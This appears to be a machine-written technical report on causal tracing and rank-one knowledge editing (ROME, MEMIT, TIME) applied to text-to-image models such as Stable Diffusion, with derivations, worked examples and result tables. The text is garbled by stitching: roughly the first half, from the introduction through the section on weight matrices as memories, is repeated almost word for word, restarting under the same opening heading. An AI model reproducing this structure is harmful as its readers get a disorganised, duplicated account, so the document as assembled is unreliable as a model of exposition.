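# Causal Tracing and Closed-Form Knowledge Editing in Text-to-Image Models

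## Image generators, causal tracing and rank-one editing

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the text at each step. Much of the research on how these models store visual knowledge has used Stable Diffusion, because its developers released the weights. Those weights encode associations such as the one between the words "Van Gogh" and thick, swirling paint. People may want to change these associations. An artist's estate may want a style removed, for example, or a model may still draw the former president for "the President of the United States" after an election. Retraining the whole model for one change is too expensive, so researchers have tried to find the responsible weights and change only those.

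Causal tracing and closed-form editing both come from work on language models in 2022. Causal tracing corrupts a network's input, restores a single internal activation, and measures how much of the original output returns. A closed-form edit then changes a weight matrix by solving one linear equation, with no gradient training of the weights. From 2023, several groups applied both steps to image generators. It was not obvious that they would work there, because image generators have different components arranged differently, and even in a language model, knowing where a fact is stored may not be enough to determine where to edit it.

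### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

A text-to-image model first passes a prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector per token. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its caption would receive similar vectors. Each token vector has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, according to the comparison in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). Version 2 switched to a larger CLIP-type encoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, and Stable Diffusion XL joins the outputs of two encoders into vectors of 2,048.

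Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, point out that the text encoder is built like a GPT-style language model. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer, through which tokens exchange information, and an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. In the self-attention layers, each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. The vector for "house" therefore contains no information about the painter, whose name comes later, while the vector for "Gogh" can draw on "Van" and everything before it, so any information the encoder provides about Van Gogh must be in the vectors from his name onward.

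The picture itself takes shape in a second network. The design goes back to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, who saved computation by running the diffusion on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels. An autoencoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand it again; in Stable Diffusion XL a 1,024-pixel-wide picture corresponds to a grid 128 cells wide. During training, a denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives a latent $z_t$ with some amount of random noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and learns to predict that noise from the latent, the noise level $t$ and the token vectors $c$:

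$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2 .$$

To make a new picture, the sampler starts with a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the sampler removes part of it. They repeat these steps, 50 times in the comparison images that Podell and colleagues show. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the finished latent into the picture of the house.

In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL the denoising network is a U-Net, so called because it narrows the grid to a coarse resolution and then widens it again. (Many newer generators use a diffusion transformer in its place.) Three kinds of layer alternate inside it. Residual layers work on small neighbourhoods of the grid, self-attention layers pass information between distant positions, and cross-attention layers bring in the text. In a cross-attention layer each position of the image grid supplies a query,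 and each prompt token supplies an attention key and an attention value:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The rows of $Q$ are image features multiplied by a learned matrix $W_Q$, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are token vectors multiplied by $W_K$ and $W_V$, and $d$ is the length of a query. For each image position, the query's dot products with the keys give one score per token, the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the attention values. A patch that is turning into a roof might put most of its weight on "house". Because $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply only token vectors, the attention keys and values for a given prompt stay the same at every denoising step and for every starting noise, while the queries change as the picture develops.

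### Guidance, and how to score the result

The sampler does not use the U-Net's prediction as it stands. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a simple way to trade variety among the samples for the quality of each one. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. During sampling they run the network both ways and exaggerate the difference:

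$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

With $w=0$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger $w$ pushes the latent further from what the network would have drawn without a prompt. Another common form, used in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), starts from the promptless prediction and adds $s$ times the difference between the prompted and promptless predictions. The two forms agree when $s=1+w$. Podell and colleagues made their comparison images at a scale of 8.0. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all use the method (*Generative Models*, 2026).

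Guidance runs the U-Net twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. If an intervention changes only the output of the run with the prompt, the combined prediction multiplies that change by $1+w$, so a small disturbance inside the model can have a large effect.

Someone also has to decide whether the finished picture looks like a Van Gogh, and over thousands of pictures that someone is usually CLIP. Hessel and colleagues proposed the measure in *CLIPScore* (2021) as a way to grade captions for a given image; research on image generators uses it in the other direction, to grade images for a given prompt. One CLIP network encodes the image as $\mathbf v$, the other encodes the text as $\mathbf c$, and the score rises with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the definition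 as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf c,\mathbf v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(\mathbf c,\mathbf v),0).$$

CLIP score is a rough measure. When Podell and colleagues asked users to choose their favourite output from four models, the two variants of Stable Diffusion XL received about 85% of the choices against versions 1.5 and 2.1, yet their CLIP scores did not reflect the improvement. Hessel and colleagues found the score relatively weak on news captions, where a good match requires knowledge of the context, so it may also be unreliable for testing whether an edited model draws the right president. The test is also somewhat circular, at least for Stable Diffusion 1, because the score is computed with a network from the same family as the text encoder under study.

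### From aspirin to attention heads

The logic of causal tracing predates the networks it is now used to study. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, Pearl (2013) showed how to measure the part of an effect that passes through one particular route. In his example, a drug gives patients headaches, and some of them take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's total effect combines its direct effect with its effect through aspirin. To isolate the aspirin route, one would withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin he would have taken if he had received the drug. Pearl's indirect effect is the difference in outcome between this hypothetical situation and ordinary non-treatment.

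Researchers can run a neural network on the same input repeatedly and overwrite any internal value, so they can compare the same case with and without an intervention, which is impossible with a patient in a clinic. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of one component, such as a single neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the component to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

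The effects were concentrated. In a companion test on ambiguous pronouns in the small version of GPT-2, they intervened on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Intervening on ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the method to facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (the Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. Each trace takes three runs.

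In the clean run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record every hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, where $i$ is the token and $l$ the layer, along with the probability $\mathbb P[o]$ of the right answer $o$, "Seattle". In the corrupted run they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The model can no longer make out which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $\mathbb P_*[o]$. The restored run repeats the corrupted one with a single exception: at one token and one layer, the researchers put back the hidden state from the clean run and let the rest of the computation proceed. Two differences summarize the outcome:

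$$\text{TE}=\mathbb P[o]-\mathbb P_*[o],\qquad \text{IE}=\mathbb P_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{(l)}}[o]-\mathbb P_*[o].$$

TE is the total effect of the corruption, and IE is the indirect effect of the state $h_i^{(l)}$. Computing IE for every token and layer gives a map of where restoration helps.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoration helped in two regions. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its prediction there. The other was the middle layers at the last subject token (for example, "le" if the tokenizer splits "Needle"). Restoring a single hidden state at that token had the largest effect in layer 15, where it raised the probability by an average of 8.7 points, almost half of what the noise had removed.

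A hidden state sums the contributions of all the layers below it, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points, while attention reached only 1.6. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time to get these figures, about a fifth of the network's depth. The effect was therefore localized only to a band of layers.

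A further experiment strengthened the case for the MLPs. The team again restored a clean hidden state at the subject token, but froze the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs, so the restored state could not act through them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept theirs. Freezing the attention layers produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. So the clean subject state must pass through the middle MLPs before it can help the model recall the fact.

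The pattern is an average, and individual facts depart from it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. The method also depends on the amount of noise, because mild corruption leaves too little damage to repair. Larger models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, gave similar maps, though attention in the early layers mattered more. Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that an MLP in the middle of the network takes in a vector that identifies the subject and outputs a vector that encodes the subject's properties, and that attention later copies this output to the end of the prompt.

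### A weight matrix as a memory

Tracing deals with activations, which exist only while the model runs. Changing a fact permanently requires changing weights, so Meng and colleagues needed an account of how an MLP could store a fact. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues had proposed that the first matrix of the MLP detects patterns in the input and the second supplies a stored vector for each pattern. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix, $W$, as a whole. Its input is a vector $k$, the MLP's inner activation after the nonlinearity, and its output is $v=Wk$. If $k$ represents the Space Needle and $v$ represents what the model has stored about it, then $W$ works as a lookup table. This report calls $k$ the edit key and $v$ the edit value, which are unrelated to the attention keys and values of a cross-attention layer.

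## Image generators, causal tracing and rank-one editing

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the text at each step. Much of the research on how these models store visual knowledge has used Stable Diffusion, because its developers released the weights. Those weights encode associations, such as the one between "Van Gogh" and thick, swirling paint. An artist's estate may want the model to stop reproducing a style, and after an election the model may show the wrong person for "the President of the United States". Retraining the whole model for one such change is too expensive, so researchers have tried to find the responsible weights and edit only those.

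Causal tracing and closed-form editing both come from work on language models in 2022. Causal tracing corrupts a network's input, restores a single internal activation, and measures how much of the original output returns. A closed-form edit then changes a weight matrix by solving one linear equation, with no gradient training of the weights. From 2023, several groups applied both methods to image generators. It was not obvious that the methods would transfer, because image generators have different parts in a different arrangement. Even in a language model, knowing where a fact is stored may not be enough to decide where to edit it.

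### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion first passes a prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", to a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector per token. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of image and text networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Each token vector has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, according to the comparison in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). Version 2 has a larger encoder of the same type and vectors of 1,024 numbers, and Stable Diffusion XL joins the outputs of two encoders into vectors of 2,048.

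The encoder's architecture matters a good deal for editing. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that it is built like a GPT-style language model. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. In the self-attention layers, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The vector for "house" therefore contains no information about the painter, whose name comes later, while the vector for "Gogh" can draw on "Van" and everything before it. Anything the encoder contributes about Van Gogh must be in the vectors from his name onward.

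The picture itself takes shape in a second network. The design goes back to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, who saved computation by running the diffusion on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels. An autoencoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand it again; in Stable Diffusion XL a picture 1,024 pixels wide corresponds to a grid 128 cells wide. During training, a denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives a latent $z_t$ with some amount of random noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and learns to predict that noise from the latent, the noise level $t$ and the token vectors $c$:

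$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2 .$$

To make a new picture, the sampler starts with a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and these steps repeat, 50 times in the comparison images that Podell and colleagues show. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the finished latent into the picture of the house.

In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL the denoising network is a U-Net, which narrows the grid to a coarse resolution and then widens it again. (Many newer generators have a diffusion transformer in its place.) Residual layers work on small neighbourhoods of the grid, self-attention layers pass information between distant positions, and cross-attention layers bring in the text. In a cross-attention layer each position of the image grid supplies a query, and each prompt token supplies an attention key and an attention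 value:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The rows of $Q$ are image features multiplied by a learned matrix $W_Q$, and the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the token vectors multiplied by learned matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The number of entries in each query is $d$. For each image position, the dot product of its query with each key gives a score for that token. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the attention values under those weights. A patch that is turning into a roof might put most of its weight on "house". Because $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply only token vectors, the attention keys and values for a given prompt are the same at every denoising step and for every starting noise, while the queries change as the image develops.

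### Guidance, and how to score the result

The sampler does not use the U-Net's prediction as it stands. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a simple way to trade variety among the samples for the quality of each one. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. During sampling they run the network both ways and exaggerate the difference:

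$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

With $w=0$, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger $w$ pushes the latent further from what the network would have produced without a prompt. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives another common form, which starts from the promptless prediction and adds $s$ times the difference between the prompted prediction and the promptless one. The two forms agree when $s=1+w$. The makers of DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted the method, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

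Guidance runs the U-Net twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. If an intervention changes only the run with the prompt, guidance multiplies its effect on the combined prediction by $1+w$, so a small disturbance inside the model can become large.

Someone also has to decide whether the finished picture looks like a Van Gogh, and over thousands of pictures researchers usually leave that job to CLIP. Hessel and colleagues proposed the measure in *CLIPScore* (2021) as a way to grade captions for a given image; people who work on image generators turn it round and grade images for a given prompt. One CLIP network encodes the image as $\mathbf v$, the other encodes the text as $\mathbf c$, and the score rises with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the definition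 as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf c,\mathbf v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(\mathbf c,\mathbf v),0).$$

The CLIP score is a rough measure. When Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite among the outputs of four models, the two variants of Stable Diffusion XL took about 85% of the choices against versions 1.5 and 2.1, yet CLIP scores did not reflect the improvement. Hessel and colleagues found the score relatively weak on news captions, where judging a match requires knowledge of the context, so it may be unreliable for testing whether an edited model now draws the right president. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, at least for Stable Diffusion 1, because the scoring model comes from the same family as the text encoder under study.

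### From aspirin to attention heads

The logic of causal tracing is older than these networks. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, Pearl (2013) worked out how to measure the part of an effect that passes through one particular route. In his standard example, a drug causes headaches as a side effect, some patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect combines its direct effect on the disease with its effect through aspirin. To isolate the aspirin route, one would withhold the drug but give patients the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug. The indirect effect is the difference between the outcome in that case and the outcome of simply withholding the drug.

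A researcher can run a neural network on the same input any number of times and overwrite any internal value during a run. This makes it possible to compare the same case with and without an intervention, which a clinic cannot do with a patient. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component, such as a single neuron, to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

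The effects were concentrated in a small part of the model. In a companion test on ambiguous pronouns in the small version of GPT-2, the researchers intervened on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

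Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the method to facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (the Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. Each trace requires three runs of the model.

In the clean run the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record every hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, where $i$ is the token and $l$ the layer, along with the probability $\mathbb P[o]$ of the right answer $o$, "Seattle". In the corrupted run they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The input no longer identifies the building, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $\mathbb P_*[o]$. The restored run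 repeats the corrupted one with a single exception: at one token and one layer, the researchers put back the hidden state from the clean run and let the rest of the computation proceed. Two differences summarize the outcome:

$$\text{TE}=\mathbb P[o]-\mathbb P_*[o],\qquad \text{IE}=\mathbb P_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{(l)}}[o]-\mathbb P_*[o].$$

TE is the total effect of the corruption, and IE is the indirect effect of the state $h_i^{(l)}$. Computing IE for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring the state helps.

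Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states helped in two regions. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model predicts the next word directly from there. The other was the middle layers at the last subject token, the end of "Needle" in the example. The average effect of restoring a single hidden state peaked there, in layer 15, at 8.7 points, almost half the total effect.

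A hidden state sums up the contributions of all the layers below it, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contributions at only 1.6. The researchers had to restore ten consecutive layers at a time, a fifth of the network's depth, to get these figures, because restoring one layer's MLP output had almost no effect. They therefore found a band of layers, which is less precise than "localized" may suggest.

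A further experiment gave more evidence for the role of the MLPs. The team again restored a hidden state at the subject token, but froze the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs so that the clean state could not act through them. States in the lowest layers then lost their influence, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers did not produce this difference. The clean subject vector apparently has to pass through the middle MLPs before the model can use it to recall the fact.

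The pattern is an average, and individual facts differ from it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, "Windows". The method also needs enough noise, because mild corruption leaves too little damage to repair. Two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), gave similar maps, though attention in the early layers mattered more. From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that an MLP in the middle of the network takes in a vector that identifies the subject and outputs a vector that encodes the subject's properties, and that attention later copies this output to the end of the prompt.

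### A weight matrix as a memory

Tracing deals with activations, which exist only while the model runs. To change a fact for good one has to change weights, and that requires some view of how an MLP could hold a fact. Geva and colleagues had offered one in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020): the first matrix of the MLP detects patterns in the input, and the second supplies a stored vector for each pattern. Meng and colleagues took the second matrix, $W$, as a whole. Its input is a vector $k$, the MLP's inner activation after the nonlinearity, and its output is $v=Wk$. If $k$ stands for the Space Needle and $v$ for its properties, then $W$ works as a lookup table from edit keys to edit values. (These have no connection with the attention keys and values of a cross-attention layer.)

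Suppose training has left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to a large collection of such pairs, with the keys as columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as columns of $V$. Then $WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$. The editor wants a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible and also satisfies $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ exactly, where $k_*$ is the key for the subject and $v_*$ the value that would make the model produce the new fact. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $\hat WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtract the first equation from the second, write $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, and the unknown $V$ drops out:

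$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired value and the value the old matrix returns. The denominator is a scalar that scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly the desired value. $C$ records which directions the existing keys occupy. Nobody has the original keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

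A two-dimensional example shows the effect of $C^{-1}$. Suppose $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so existing keys lie mostly along the first axis, and let $k_*=(1,1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,\,1)$ and the denominator is 1.25. The edit shifts the output for an existing key $(1,0)$ by 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change at $k_*$, and the output for a key $(0,1)$ by 80%. Without $C^{-1}$, each would shift by 50%. The formula therefore moves an edit's side effects toward directions that stored keys seldom use, but it cannot eliminate them.

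To choose $k_*$, Meng and colleagues prepend each of 50 short random texts to the subject and average the MLP's inner activation at the last subject token. They use gradient descent to find $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the new object likely while leaving the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" roughly unchanged. This search optimizes a vector rather than the weights, and only the last step, the change to $W$, is closed-form.

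To test the edits they built a dataset of 21,919 false statements, CounterFact. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the edited model finds the new object more probable than the old one. Generality is the same share on paraphrases. Specificity is the share of related subjects, which the edit should leave alone, for which the true object still wins. On GPT-2 XL the results were as follows, in percent:

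| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changed outputs about neighbouring subjects or failed to carry over to paraphrases. ROME mostly avoided both problems, though human readers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the capped fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18. The team took the match with the tracing map as confirmation of their hypothesis, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes later evidence that traced locations are not always the best places to edit.

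ROME writes one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) replaced ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit over a whole batch of new pairs, which also has a closed-form solution. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J with an efficacy of 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact after another.

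### From the next word to a picture

ROME's editing method is easier to transfer to image generators than causal tracing is, because any matrix that multiplies a vector can serve as $W$ in its algebra. The approach had its first success with images. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau and colleagues edited a layer of a GAN, an older type of image generator, by treating it as a linear associative memory. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) gives the example of a generator edited to draw trees where it used to draw domes.

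A causal trace of GPT-2 XL covers the layers and tokens of a single network. Stable Diffusion has a text encoder and a U-Net, and knowledge of Van Gogh could lie in either, or in the cross-attention matrices that connect them. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in the U-Net, in addition to the encoder's 12 blocks. They can restore the state of one token in the encoder, much as in GPT-2, but in the U-Net they restore the output of an entire layer.

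The text encoder runs once per prompt, but the U-Net runs at every denoising step, and Basu and colleagues restore the clean activations at each step. Restoring a U-Net layer can therefore move the image toward the original dozens of times. The restored activations also come from a partly denoised version of the clean image, so they may transfer some of the image itself along with any knowledge of the style.

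The last difference is in the output. A language model assigns a probability to "Seattle", and the indirect effect is the difference between two such probabilities. A generated painting of a house has no single correct version and changes with the starting noise, so causal tracing has to use a measure such as CLIP score, with the weaknesses described above. Editing has the same problem. ROME finds $v_*$ by raising the probability of one word, but an image generator needs a target from another source, such as the model's own vectors for a different prompt.

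## Editing cross-attention directly: TIME and Unified Concept Editing

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented what they believed was the first model editor for text-to-image generators. They chose which weights to edit based on the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 rather than causal tracing. In that model, the prompt reaches the U-Net only through cross-attention. The cross-attention keys and values stay the same throughout denoising, so one edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$ affects the whole generation process. Their method, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), edits both matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers and leaves the text encoder unchanged. These matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, and an edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

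Every word of the prompt passes through the cross-attention key and value matrices, which makes them convenient to edit. It also makes a successful edit there weak evidence of where the model stores an association. Changing these matrices could turn roses blue even if the association between roses and red is stored in the text encoder or deeper in the U-Net.

### Pairing the tokens of two prompts

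TIME changes what the model draws when a prompt doesn't specify an attribute. The user supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that adds the new attribute, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each source token with the same word in the destination prompt and discards the vector for "blue", which has no match.

The edit retains the colour because each token's vector in the encoder can include information from earlier tokens, so the destination vector for "roses" carries some information about "blue". The vectors for "a", "pack" and "of" are identical in the two prompts, since nothing before them differs. Their target outputs are therefore the matrix's existing ones, and only "roses" and any tokens after it get new targets. The method depends on word order, since in "roses that are blue" the vector for "roses" would contain no information about the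 colour.

In the terms introduced for ROME, each source vector $c_i$ is an edit key. Its edit value is the output that the unedited matrix $W$ gives for the partner vector $c_i^*$, so $v_i^*=Wc_i^*$. ROME needs a gradient search to find its edit value, while TIME gets one from a single matrix multiplication. (When the matrix is $W_K$, the edit value is itself an attention key, an unlucky clash of names.)

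TIME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that sends the source vectors close to these targets without moving far from the original:

$$L(\hat W)=\sum_i\lVert \hat Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \hat W-W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The last term is the sum of the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and the editor sets its weight $\lambda>0$. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to $\hat W$ and set the result to zero:

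$$2\sum_i(\hat Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^{\top}+2\lambda(\hat W-W)=0 .$$

Moving everything that contains $\hat W$ to the left gives

$$\hat W\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}\Big)=\lambda W+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^{\top},$$

and multiplying by an inverse finishes the job:

$$\hat W=\Big(\lambda W+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists, because the matrices $c_ic_i^{\top}$ have no negative eigenvalues and $\lambda I$ raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. In practice, Orgad and colleagues found the computation numerically unstable for $\lambda$ below 0.01. Each of the 32 matrices has its own equation, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

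### A worked example in two dimensions

With a single pair $(c,v^*)$, the solution simplifies to

$$\hat W-W=\frac{(v^*-Wc)\,c^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

If $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and the editor wants $c=(1,0)$ to give $v^*=(0,1)$, the desired change is $v^*-Wc=(-1,1)$. With $\lambda=1$, the denominator is 2, so the edited matrix makes half of that change and outputs $(0.5,\,0.5)$ for $c$. With $\lambda=0.1$, it makes 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the change.

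The same matrix also acts on inputs that the editor never mentioned. An input $x$ shifts by $(v^*-Wc)$ times $c^{\top}x/(\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2)$, so what matters is its dot product with $c$:

| Input | Before the edit | TIME, λ = 1 | TIME, λ = 0.1 | ROME with C = I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), perpendicular | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
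| (0.6, 0.8), a neighbour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0, 1.4) |

The perpendicular input has a dot product of zero with $c$ and does not move. The neighbour has a dot product of 0.6 and moves 0.6 times as far as the target. This overlap is why the edit damages related concepts. If $c$ is the vector for "roses" and the neighbour is the vector for "tulips", turning roses blue also shifts tulips toward blue. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this drift only by weakening the edit in the same proportion.

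Generality depends on the same effect that causes this leakage. The word "roses" has slightly different vectors in "a vase of roses" and "a pack of roses", and the edit carries over from one to the other only because their dot product is large. The formula has no information about which nearby vectors should change with the edit.

The last column shows ROME's rank-one update with its matrix $C$ set to the identity, which gives $(v^*-Wc)c^{\top}/\lVert c\rVert^2$, TIME's single-pair formula with $\lambda=0$. This update maps $c$ exactly to $v^*$, but the neighbour's output still moves by 0.6 of the edit. ROME's actual $C$ gives extra protection to directions that stored keys often use, while TIME's $\lambda I$ protects all directions equally.

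Matching an edit's target exactly may matter less than it seems. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) expressed ROME's exact constraint and MEMIT's least-squares fit as two versions of the same objective, and introduced a batched form of the exact constraint. In language models, the two approaches performed about equally well and degraded the model in similar ways.

### How well TIME edits

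Orgad and colleagues built a dataset, TIMED, to measure both sides of this trade-off. Each of its 147 entries has a source and a destination prompt, five related prompts that should follow the edit, and five that should not. For the edit from "A dog" to "A green dog", the prompts that should follow include "A puppy", "A chihuahua" and "A pixel art of a dog". Those that should stay the same are "A cat", "A bunny", "A hyena", "A fox" and "A wolf". These are deliberately close to the edited prompt, which makes the test of specificity demanding.

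The team generated 24 images per prompt, and a CLIP model decided whether each image fitted the source or the destination text better. They dropped 43 entries for which the unedited model failed even when the prompt named the attribute, since TIME can only redirect the model to something it can already draw. On the remaining 104 entries, they compared TIME with the unedited model and with an "oracle", the unedited model given the explicit destination prompt wherever a change was wanted:

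| | Unedited | TIME | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (%) | 10.5 | 88.1 | 98.1 |
| Generality (%) | 12.3 | 69.0 | 94.7 |
| Specificity (%) | 90.1 | 68.3 | 90.1 |
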